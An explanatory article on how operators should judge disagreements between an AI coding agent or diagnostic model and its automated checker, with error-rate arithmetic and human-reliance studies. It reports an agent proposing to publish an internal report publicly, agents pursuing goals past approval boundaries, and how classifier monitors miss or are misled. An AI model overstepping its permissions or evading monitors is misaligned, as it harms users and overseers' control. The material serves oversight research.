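# Training operators for disagreement between an AI system and its checker

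## What is a disagreement state, and why does it reach a person?

Many organisations now run AI systems in pairs. One system, the primary model, does the work, such as answering a question, suggesting a diagnosis or carrying out a task on a computer. A second automated system, the checker, judges what the primary model produces. A checker that watches behaviour over time is usually called a monitor. Most of the time the two systems agree and nobody needs to do anything. When they give incompatible judgements about the same case, the pair is in a disagreement state, and a person may have to decide which system to believe. That person, the operator, may be a user, a reviewer or an engineer on call. Training prepares operators for this decision, which they may face rarely and with little time.

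Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a case at the company itself. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program in which one of Anthropic's Claude models writes software and runs commands on the user's behalf. The agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it proposed publishing the report on a public code-sharing site. A separate classifier blocked this, and the software asked the user what to do next. The agent need not have been hostile to propose this. Anthropic's engineers tune the classifier mainly against honest mistakes and overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve.

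### How auto mode handles a dispute

In its manual setting, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Users approve 97 per cent of these prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many do so by reflex. Auto mode hands most of these decisions to the classifier. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions, except for users who had pinned another setting. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation now lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards.

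A proposed action is first checked against fixed rules. Users and administrators can write rules that allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt, and a matching rule normally decides the outcome immediately. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code. Reading files and editing them inside the working directory mostly need no approval. The remaining actions, mainly shell commands, network requests and changes outside the project, go to the classifier.

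By design, the classifier receives only the user's messages, the agent's commands (minus read-only lookups) and a file of standing project instructions. It does not receive the agent's own prose or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's prose might persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and that hostile text in a web page or file might steer it. Leaving this material out also removes context. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. The two systems can therefore disagree simply because they have different information.

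The check has two passes. The first answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second pass reasons through the same record before deciding, which clears many of the actions the first pass flagged. Anthropic's own tests confirm that the checker still produces both false alarms, where it flags something acceptable, and misses, where it passes something it should have stopped.

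When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path rather than work around the block. In most sessions the stated reason is only the name of the matching rule, such as data exfiltration (sending data somewhere it should not go). The user gets a notification and can approve a retry from a list of blocked actions. The agent carries on without waiting for the user, and it usually finds another way.

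After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Neither threshold is configurable. The session total resets only when it reaches twenty and triggers a pause. If the user approves the prompted action, auto mode resumes.

During an unattended run, there is no one to prompt. When Anthropic's engineers first described the design, such a run ended once it hit a limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the agent keeps working, so a long unattended job can pass through many disagreement states before anyone learns of one.

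OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, its coding agent. When the main agent wants to act outside its sandbox (the restricted space where it can work freely), a second agent reviews the request and returns a decision with a rationale. If the request is refused, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. OpenAI separates acting from reviewing because an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle.

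### A medical design that puts the person elsewhere

Stanford's ensemble monitoring model also pairs a primary model with a checker, but it blocks nothing. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) use it to monitor software that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Hospitals cannot inspect how commercial detectors work, so the Stanford team trained five neural networks of its own to do the same job. All five submodels examine each scan, and the monitor calculates the percentage that give the same yes-or-no answer as the product, from 0 per cent (none) to 100 per cent (all five).

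Cut-offs turn the count into advice, and they depend on what the product reports. When the product reports a bleed, agreement from all five submodels raises the radiologist's confidence, three or four leave it unchanged, and two or fewer lower it. When the product reports no bleed, confidence falls only if all five submodels disagree, so it stays unchanged even if four of them report a bleed. The team chose these cut-offs with expert radiologists, based on the product's accuracy at each level of agreement. Cut-offs that lowered confidence more readily would send doctors back to many scans that the product had read correctly. In a graded system like this one, somebody has to decide in advance how much disagreement deserves a person's attention.

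The doctor sees the result as red, yellow or green while reading the scan, according to the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie (*Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model*). In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) name three responses to the result: proceed, take a closer look, or seek a second opinion.

The radiologist is already looking at the scan, and the signal only changes how closely to look. When Claude Code interrupts a developer after a third block, the developer may have spent the past hour on something else, and has to work out what the agent was doing before judging whether it should continue. Experience from radiology therefore probably applies better to AI operators who review every case than to those whom a system calls in without context. Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on stored scans,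 and their estimate of its benefit also leaves out radiologists' errors, because it assumes that a radiologist who takes another look always gets the answer right.

### What the operator can and cannot see

Five states are possible once a checker stands beside a primary model.

| State | Example | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | The agent proposes a harmless command and the classifier passes it | Agreement, or nothing at all |
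| Checker right, primary model wrong | The agent proposes to publish an internal report and the classifier blocks it | A disagreement |
| Checker wrong, primary model right | The agent sends code to a company server that the classifier does not recognise, and the classifier blocks it | A disagreement, with the same kind of notice |
| Shared error | The detector and all five submodels overlook a very faint bleed | Agreement, or nothing at all |
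| Checker silent, late or unavailable | The classifier's request fails or times out | An error message, a refusal without a verdict, or nothing |

A correct objection and a false alarm produce the same kind of notice, so the operator can see that the systems conflict but needs other evidence to tell which one is right.

Agreement is ambiguous too. In a shared error, the primary model and the checker are wrong in the same way, so no disagreement appears to prompt a review. In the Stanford test, the commercial detector misread 592 of 2,919 scans, and all five submodels agreed with it in 138 of those cases. Most of the 138 involved extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely mimic a bleed. Fang and colleagues warn that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. These proportions can't be applied directly to a clinic, because 45 per cent of the test scans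 contained a bleed, against about 17 per cent in the hospital's own recent count. The team also could not find out whether the manufacturer had trained its detector on the same public data as the submodels, which would make shared errors more likely.

A similar worry applies to Claude Code. Its classifier is a Claude model, Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and if that model is unavailable, the software can fall back on the model running the session. The classifier still works from a different record, which should help, but two copies of one model probably share some blind spots.

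A command that runs without comment may have passed the classifier, or a fixed rule may have let it through unexamined. If the classifier fails to return a required verdict, Claude Code normally refuses the action. The user may then see a message that a named model is "temporarily unavailable" and that auto mode cannot determine whether the action is safe. Some of these refusals trigger no notification and do not appear in the list of blocked actions. Anthropic tells users to check the line of text beneath the command, whose wording distinguishes a classifier failure from an objection. An operator who mistakes a failure for an objection will look for a danger that no system has reported.

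### Which disputes reach a person, and what the person can do

Designers settle many disputes beforehand with a precedence rule, which sets which system to obey when two conflict. Claude Code has several such rules. A hard block, such as the built-in one against data exfiltration, applies whatever the user says in the conversation, so a user who wants the action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A soft block does not apply if the action falls under a listed exception or the user has directly and specifically described it. For example, the agent may overwrite the project's shared history if the user asks for that exact operation, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". An administrator can also do the opposite and require a prompt before any command that begins with "git push", the usual way to send code to the shared repository, though the same operation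 written in another form does not trigger the prompt.

The argument for settling disputes automatically is that a wrong block usually just makes the agent retry once, whereas a wrong approval can permanently destroy data. Sending every block to a person would also bring back the stream of prompts that people had stopped reading.

A disagreement can't be settled automatically when the agent's retries fail. Three blocks in a row mean that the agent has not found an acceptable path, but the reason is unclear from the blocks alone. Anthropic's engineers describe the limit as a backstop against a compromised or overeager agent that keeps pursuing something the user would not want. According to the documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about the user's infrastructure. Both explanations can be true across many sessions, but they call for opposite responses, so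 the operator at the prompt has to work out which one applies.

Other disputes need a person because only a person has the missing fact. In one example from Anthropic's engineering account, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel copies of the code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Neither model can work out what the user meant. In a disputed brain scan, whether there is a bleed doesn't depend on anyone's intent, and the radiologist has the skill to look for it. The coding user knows what they asked for but may have little idea what the command would do.

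That affects which of the four available choices makes sense. The operator can allow the action, halt it, gather evidence or escalate.

Allowing an action in Claude Code takes some precision. If a user types that the agent may force-push (overwrite the shared history), the approval doesn't count until they name the branch, and it then normally covers only that one action. Halting is easy when the disputed step is an upload. It may cause problems when the agent is halfway through changing a database, and delaying a decision about a brain scan can harm the patient. Gathering evidence means reading the full command and looking up the rule it triggered, because the notice contains little more than a label. Escalating means going to someone with more knowledge or authority, such as the server's owner or a second radiologist.

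### Terms for operator error

In research on people who work with automated systems, automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated judgement instead of checking for oneself. For example, a classifier blocks a command as data exfiltration, and the developer drops the task without reading the command, which would only have copied a file to the company's own storage. The developer would show the same bias towards the agent by approving the command unread because the agent is usually right.

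Complacency means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. Suppose a user reads the agent's commands every evening for a week, then stops because nothing has gone wrong. Stopping is complacent if the classifier still lets through enough harmful commands to make the reading worthwhile, and sensible otherwise.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a user makes an omission error when their agent deletes the wrong branches and they find out only a month later because no block notice appeared. Omission errors are more likely when the AI system and its checker make the same mistake, because the checker then doesn't flag the problem.

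A commission error is the mistake of following automated advice that is wrong. For example, a radiologist might report a bleed because the detector marked one, when the bright patch on the scan is a harmless calcium deposit. In a disagreement state, the operator can make this error by approving the agent's harmful command or by upholding the checker's false alarm, so a general habit of distrusting automation gives little protection.

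## How much does a disagreement tell the operator?

When the checker blocks an action, the operator needs to know how likely the action is to be harmful. That depends on three rates. Prevalence is the share of proposed actions that are harmful. The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that the checker blocks, or one minus the miss rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

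### From error rates to a probability

Prevalence times the detection rate gives the share of all actions that are both harmful and blocked. The harmless share times the false-alarm rate gives the share that are harmless and blocked. A block is right as often as harmful blocked actions occur among all blocked actions. With prevalence p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f:

P(harmful, given a block) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

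The same result is easier to use in odds, where a probability of one in 100 becomes 1 to 99:

odds after a block = p/(1 − p) × d/f

p/(1 − p) is the prior odds, which depend on the work. d/f is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the checker objects to harmful actions than to harmless ones. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Anthropic published both error rates for auto mode in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the false-alarm rate was 0.4 per cent. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 overeager actions from real sessions, so it caught 83 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.83 divided by 0.004, or about 208.

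If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 2 per cent of its blocks are correct. If one action in 100 is harmful, the same classifier makes 8,300 correct blocks and 3,960 false ones per million actions, so 68 per cent of its blocks are correct.

The operator therefore needs to know roughly how common harmful proposals are, and neither of Anthropic's posts gives that figure. The nearest one comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic examined after its safety pipeline flagged them. Of the flagged sessions in auto mode, 2.4 per cent contained a severely harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The operator can't use this figure as the share of harmful proposals in ordinary work, because it covers only flagged sessions and leaves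 out any actions the classifier stopped.

The 17 per cent is also uncertain. It comes from about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, which leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Any miss rate in that range would still put the likelihood ratio between about 175 and 227. The false-alarm rate affects the ratio much more. Halving it would double the ratio, whereas catching every harmful action would raise the ratio only to 250.

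The classifier's quick first pass flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of harmful ones, so it is only about 11 times as likely to flag a harmful action as a harmless one. The second pass raises this ratio to 208 by clearing most of the false alarms, but it also misses more harmful actions.

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands planted in a study. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it, though the company says not to treat this as a rate for real traffic. The August post gives no new false-alarm rate, so these results barely change the calculation.

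### An independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found very different rates. They gave Claude Code 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The prompts covered four routine tasks: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing leftover files. The prompts varied in how precisely the user named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was.

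The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to the counts in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, 142 of these went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142, a miss rate of 81.0 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-alarm rate of 19.8 per cent. The likelihood ratio is about 0.96, so a block is almost no evidence of whether an action was authorised. Overall, 56 per cent of the actions were unauthorised, compared with 55 per cent of the blocked ones.

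| Share of actions that are harmful | Chance that a blocked action is harmful, at Anthropic's rates | The same chance at the rates of Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 1% |
| 56 in 100 | 99.6% | 55% |

Some of the gap arises because auto mode allows most file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits of this kind, and Ji and colleagues counted the unauthorised ones as misses. When the agent lacked the usual command for clearing out files, it often edited the underlying records directly, and the miss rate on that job reached 92.9 per cent. But leaving out the edits doesn't make a block more informative. Of the 160 actions the classifier examined, it blocked 29.7 per cent of the unauthorised ones and 31.9 per cent of the authorised ones, a ratio of 0.93.

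The choice of tasks probably explains more. Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work, where most harmless actions look harmless. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so the classifier had to work out where the user's permission ended. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9.2 per cent in low-risk settings to 34.8 per cent in high-risk ones, which suggests it was responding to how dangerous an action looked. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap with Anthropic's figures to the different workload and see no contradiction. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April, so their test is more useful as a warning about vague requests than as a measurement of the current product.

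So an operator can't use the same likelihood ratio for every dispute. A block during routine work may greatly raise the operator's estimate of the odds of harm, while a block after an instruction like "clean this up" may hardly change it.

A checker's ratio also depends on the information it has. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous coding tasks and gave each a safe twin with the same files, request and command, differing only in the code of the tool that the command ran. TS-Guard, a checker that reads only text, blocked 8.8 per cent of both the dangerous and the safe commands, a ratio of exactly 1. The team's own checker first ran each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and received a report of what the command had done. It blocked 84.3 per cent of the dangerous commands and 1.0 per cent of the safe ones, a ratio of roughly 85. Without the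 report, the same model blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe commands, so making a checker stricter does not make up for a lack of relevant facts. The tests did not include an attacker who tried to detect the trial run and behave well during it.

### When is halting right?

A warning that is wrong 98 per cent of the time sounds like one to ignore, but that depends on the costs. Let P be the probability that the action is harmful, H the cost of a needless halt and L the cost of the harm. Halting wastes H when the action is harmless, an average cost of (1 − P)H. Allowing the action costs L when it is harmful, an average of PL. Halting is therefore cheaper when PL is greater than (1 − P)H, which rearranges to:

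P > H / (H + L)

If a needless halt counts as a loss of 1 and the harm as a loss of 1,000, the threshold for halting is a 1/1,001 chance of harm, or about 0.1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance of harm, the average loss is about 20 from allowing the action and just under 1 from halting, so halting is right even though 98 per cent of halts are needless. Before the block, the chance of harm was one in 10,000, well below the threshold, and allowing the action would have been right. The block therefore changes the correct decision despite probably being a false alarm.

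The values of 1 and 1,000 are only an illustration. At a 2 per cent chance of harm, halting is worthwhile only if the harm is at least 48 times as bad as a needless halt. Overwriting a scratch file may not be that bad, but deleting a production database almost certainly would be. Any damage the halt itself causes raises H. If the operator can settle the question by reading the command, doing so is better than halting outright, as long as it is less disruptive than a needless halt.

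In the stress test, more than half the actions were unauthorised. If each kind of mistake did as much harm as before, an operator should have halted every action for a closer look, including those the classifier passed.

Operators must therefore learn to act correctly on alarms that are usually false, although experience will encourage them to dismiss these alarms. An operator who investigates 49 blocks at the 2 per cent rate will find, on average, 48 harmless commands and one harmful one. Someone who overrides every block will be right 98 per cent of the time and will let through every harmful command the classifier caught. A trainer who scores operators by how often they guess correctly will reward that habit. It makes more sense to judge each decision by what the operator could have known at the time about prevalence, the checker's record on that kind of action and the consequences of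 a wrong decision.

Operators also need to be careful not to treat repeated blocks as independent evidence. If they were independent, three in a row would raise the chance of harm from one in 10,000 to 99.9 per cent. But a classifier that doesn't recognise the company's server will probably make the same mistake on every retry, so the later blocks add little evidence.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

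The same problem arises between two systems. A pass from the classifier divides the odds of harm by about six at Anthropic's rates, but leaves them almost unchanged at the stress test's rates. How often both systems are wrong together depends on whether they tend to fail on the same cases.

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions, and when they agree, the answer is wrong about 1.2 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 6 per cent of questions, and an agreed answer is wrong 6.6 per cent of the time. Disagreements also fall from 18 to 8 per cent of questions. The second model is then less useful as a check, but a team might take the fewer disagreements as good news.

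Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) report the correlation of 0.56 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives the number of independent judges equivalent to n judges with correlation ρ. For these three models, that number is 1.4.

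Larger panels don't fix this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Its unanimous answers were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if the judges were independent. Answers were marked correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, so some apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But adjusting for how much the people disagreed explained only 7 per cent of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy.

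Evidence is mixed on whether buying the checker from another company reduces shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did (correlations of 0.42 and 0.40). In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated product labelling, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, also found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but more accurate models shared more of their errors too, even when they came from different developers. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance.

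When a leading model is paired with a weaker one, their errors are more independent, with a correlation of 0.07 in tests by Hossain and colleagues. But the weaker models were wrong much more often. A majority vote of a mixed panel of eleven models was correct 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 93.3 per cent for the three leading models alone.

When the same model acts and checks, its verdict also depends on how the action is presented. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as safer when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when it appeared in a fresh context. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A separate classifier should avoid most of this bias,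 but a fresh context can't give the model knowledge it lacks.

Most of these studies measured models answering questions or judging text. None measured how often a coding agent and its classifier err on the same command, so their errors could be more or less correlated than those studies found. Anthropic's account of its classifier's misses suggests one way both systems could make the same mistake. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. If a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), an overeager agent may take this as permission to overwrite the shared history, and the classifier may read the request the same way. Even when both systems agree, the developer should therefore compare an irreversible command with their own request before it runs.

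## What do people do when two automated judgements conflict?

After a checker blocks three of an agent's commands, a developer may start refusing everything the agent proposes, including harmless commands. After a month with no blocks, the same developer may approve everything. In both cases, the developer has changed how much they rely on the agent without getting better at telling its good commands from its bad ones.

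To separate these failures, an experiment must measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. If the two rates rise or fall together, people have changed how much they rely on advice overall. If the gap between the rates widens, people have become better at telling right advice from wrong.

People's overall accuracy can rise without their getting any better at spotting an AI system's mistakes. Suppose the system is right on 75 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If people accept 70 per cent of its answers at random and reject the rest, they will be right 60 per cent of the time. If they accept 90 per cent at random, they will be right 70 per cent of the time.

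### A second opinion on every case

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments on people who already had an AI model's advice. The participants were American workers on an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. The model answered every time and was right on 15 reviews.

In the first experiment, with 428 participants, a control group saw only the model's answer. Three other groups also saw the answer of a "peer", another worker who had judged the reviews without the model's help. The peers agreed with the model on about 77, 50 or 30 per cent of reviews, depending on the group.

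All three groups showed less over-reliance (following the model when it was wrong) and more under-reliance (rejecting it when it was right). With the peers who agreed most, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about 6. This slightly widened the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, but the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the drop in over-reliance didn't outweigh the rise in under-reliance. Accuracy did not change significantly in any group.

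With changes of that size, a second opinion raises accuracy only if the primary model is right less than about 66 per cent of the time. Most coding agents propose harmless commands far more often than that. An operator who reacted as these participants did would therefore make more wrong decisions overall, though preventing harm might still justify the needless refusals.

The peers' objections also differed greatly in how strongly they indicated that the model was wrong. The peers who agreed most with the model disagreed on 40 per cent of the reviews it got wrong and 18 per cent of those it got right, a likelihood ratio of about 2.25. For those who agreed least, the figures were 73 and 69 per cent, a ratio of 1.06, so their objections were almost no evidence of an error.

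Participants reacted strongly to objections from both kinds of peer. When a high-agreement peer objected, the odds that a participant followed the model fell to about 30 per cent of the control group's odds if the model was right, and 32 per cent if it was wrong. When a low-agreement peer objected, the odds fell to 39 and 25 per cent respectively. Participants with a low-agreement peer were somewhat more likely to follow the model when it was right, but they still gave that peer's nearly uninformative objection about as much weight as others gave the more informative objection from a high-agreement peer. Even after an objection from a high-agreement peer, the model had a 57 per cent chance of being right, so a participant with no view of their own should have stayed with it.

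Many participants probably had no view of their own, since they spent an average of about five to eight seconds on each task and each review was nearly 300 words long. Lu and colleagues suggest that people may have used the level of agreement as a rough gauge of the model's accuracy instead of working out which answer was correct.

The second experiment, with 516 participants, tested whether the stated source of a second opinion matters. Some participants were told that it came from another worker and others that it came from another AI model, although all the answers came from the same pool of workers. The label made no significant difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them.

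The third experiment had 336 participants, and those outside the control group saw a second opinion only if they clicked a button. Under-reliance still rose among people who had the button, though only 75 of them used it. The most encouraging result comes from the 31 who consulted high-agreement peers. They followed wrong advice 47 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for control participants matched on traits such as age and education, and they did not reject right advice significantly more often. Their accuracy was 73 per cent, against 69 per cent for the matched controls, but that difference could be due to chance. Under-reliance rose again among the 44 who consulted low-agreement peers.

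Asking for an opinion may help because people ask when something already looks wrong. Those who used the button did so slightly more often when the model was wrong, but that difference could be chance. They also chose to ask, so they may have differed from the others in unmeasured ways that matching can't remove. For AI operators, this result applies best to a developer who asks a second model to review one doubtful command. The first two experiments are closer to a checker that interrupts without being asked.

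### Panels that agree and panels that split

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) recorded each participant's own answer before showing any advice, so they could tell who changed their mind. Their 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions from short profiles. Depending on the task, they predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

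Participants were right about 64 per cent of the time before seeing any advice. They then read the verdicts of one, three or five models, with a short explanation of each, and gave a final answer. Each model was right on 35 of the 50 cases. Participants gave better final answers with three models than with one in the income and dating tasks, but not in the reoffending task. Their answers with five models were not significantly better than with one in any task.

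A panel of three advisers was either unanimous or split two to one. The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Task | Panel | Switched when the majority was right | Switched when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Two to one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Two to one | 31% | 25% |
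| Dating | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Two to one | 37% | 35% |

A dissenting adviser mostly made people switch answers less often, whether or not switching was right. In the income task, people kept their own correct answer against a wrong majority 21 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 60 per cent when it was split. But they also adopted a correct majority's answer less often, 90 per cent of the time when the panel was unanimous and 46 per cent when it was split. The same pattern appeared in the other two tasks.

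Following a unanimous panel more often was partly sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants. But they were weaker evidence than three independent opinions, because the advisers were all decision trees (simple models that reach a verdict through a series of questions) trained on the same 500 cases. One participant explained that when the AI repeatedly presented a different view, "the majority seemed more correct".

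When four of five advisers agreed, accuracy rose after the advice in all three tasks. A three-to-two split brought no significant gain in any of them. In the income task, people who faced such a split switched to a correct majority 31 per cent of the time and to an incorrect one 32 per cent of the time. Their average confidence fell from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. When an AI system and a single checker disagree, there is no majority, so the operator's situation is probably closer to the three-to-two split than to the four-to-one split.

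Tsuchiya and Baba also gave some panels human faces, names and a conversational tone, but accuracy and reliance did not change significantly. Together with Lu and colleagues' result on labels, this suggests that people react more to the pattern of verdicts than to who appears to give them.

### When the parts of one system disagree

In both of these studies, agreement usually came with better advice, so people may have been responding to easier cases as well as to the agreement itself. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed the link between agreement and better advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

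In one study, 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times: from its photographs, from its written specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two component verdicts. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the two component verdicts agreed.

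Showing the components made participants follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted right advice 74.7 per cent of the time, up from 69.8 per cent, and overrode wrong advice 35.8 per cent of the time, down from 41.9 per cent. Their accuracy rose by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Even the best group reached only 66.9 per cent, below the 75 per cent it would have scored by accepting every verdict.

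The increase came entirely from cars on which the components agreed.

| Photograph and specification verdicts | Shown to participants? | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | No | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed | Yes | 69.4% | 53.3% |

Participants were right to ignore disagreement between the components in this experiment, because the model was correct just as often when they disagreed as when they agreed. However, participants wrongly treated agreement as proof that the model was correct. They received no feedback on their answers, so they had no chance to learn how well either signal predicted the model's accuracy. The experiment can't show whether people would use disagreement that did predict errors.

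Participants had some ability to spot bad advice. Across all conditions, they accepted about 72 per cent of the right verdicts and 61 per cent of the wrong ones. Written explanations raised accuracy by about three points, mainly because people accepted more of the right advice. But Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that explanations affected acceptance of right and wrong advice differently, so the gain doesn't show that people became better at catching errors.

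A visible disagreement sharply reduced reliance in the film-review experiments but had no effect on the car buyers. The display may explain the difference. The film-review participants saw two separate answers and had to choose. The car buyers saw a combined verdict that seemed to take both components into account, so they may have considered the conflict settled. If so, an operator would react differently to a checker's objection shown as an open dispute than to the same objection included in an overall score. Neither team compared the two displays.

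The result on agreement supports the Stanford team's warning that unanimous submodels could make doctors confident in a wrong reading of a brain scan. Some extra trust in unanimous scan readings is still justified, because agreement was informative about accuracy, unlike in the car experiment.

### When specialists settle the dispute

Breast screening offers evidence from trained people making a judgement they know well. In the United Kingdom, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, where readers make a final decision. Others also send cases that both readers want to recall.

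*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an AI tool from Google replaces the second reader, using past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Working in pairs, 22 readers arbitrated the cases that needed it when the AI was the second reader and, for comparison, those that needed it with the original two human readers. Their 8,732 decisions did not affect the women's care. Follow-up showed which women had cancer, including 136 whose cancer appeared between screening rounds and 235 whose cancer was found at the next round, about three years later.

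The arbiters rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false recalls, or 74 per cent. They also rejected 93 recalls of women who did have cancer. The original screening had found 13 of these cancers, another 28 appeared between screening rounds, and 52 were found at the next round. About one in 26 of the AI recalls that the arbiters rejected was of a woman who had cancer.

The tool had flagged 27 per cent of the cancers that appeared between rounds and 29 per cent of those found at the next round, or roughly 105 women in all. The arbiters rejected 80 of these recalls, about three-quarters, which is almost the same as the proportion of false recalls they rejected. The proportion rejected among cases that reached arbitration may be higher, because one centre did not arbitrate recalls on which the first reader and the AI agreed. For these later cancers, the arbiters seem to have discounted the AI's recalls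 without being able to tell the true ones from the false. They did much better on cancers that the original readers had found.

Arbitration removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the AI had flagged 34.0 per cent of the cancers found in the next screening round, compared with 12.8 per cent for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.1 per cent with the AI and 5.5 per cent with two human readers. But arbitration also meant that fewer women were recalled unnecessarily. In the AI group, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled rose from 88.2 to 96.8 per cent. Overall, the AI arrangement performed no worse than two human readers, within the margin the team had set.

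Many of the rejections were reasonable given what the arbiters could see. The AI draws boxes around suspicious areas, and the team could compare those boxes with the cancer's true position in 84 of the 93 cases. The AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of these, the cancer and something else in 20, and only the cancer in 24. An arbiter who looks inside a box and finds healthy tissue has good reason to reject the recall, even if a cancer is growing elsewhere.

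Arbiters could also compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones, which the AI did not analyse. Earlier images were available for 75 per cent of the 93 rejected cancers, compared with about half of all arbitrations in the AI group. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen no change since the last screening and trusted that over the AI. The readers knew which opinion came from the AI, so the study can't show whether they would have treated a colleague's recall the same way.

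AI advice can make expert decisions more accurate overall while also changing how often the experts raise an alarm. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read 758 examinations, half from women with cancer. They flagged 46 per cent of the examinations with AI support, compared with 59 per cent without it. With AI support, they caught 78 per cent of the cancers instead of 84, but correctly passed 85 per cent of the women without cancer instead of 67.

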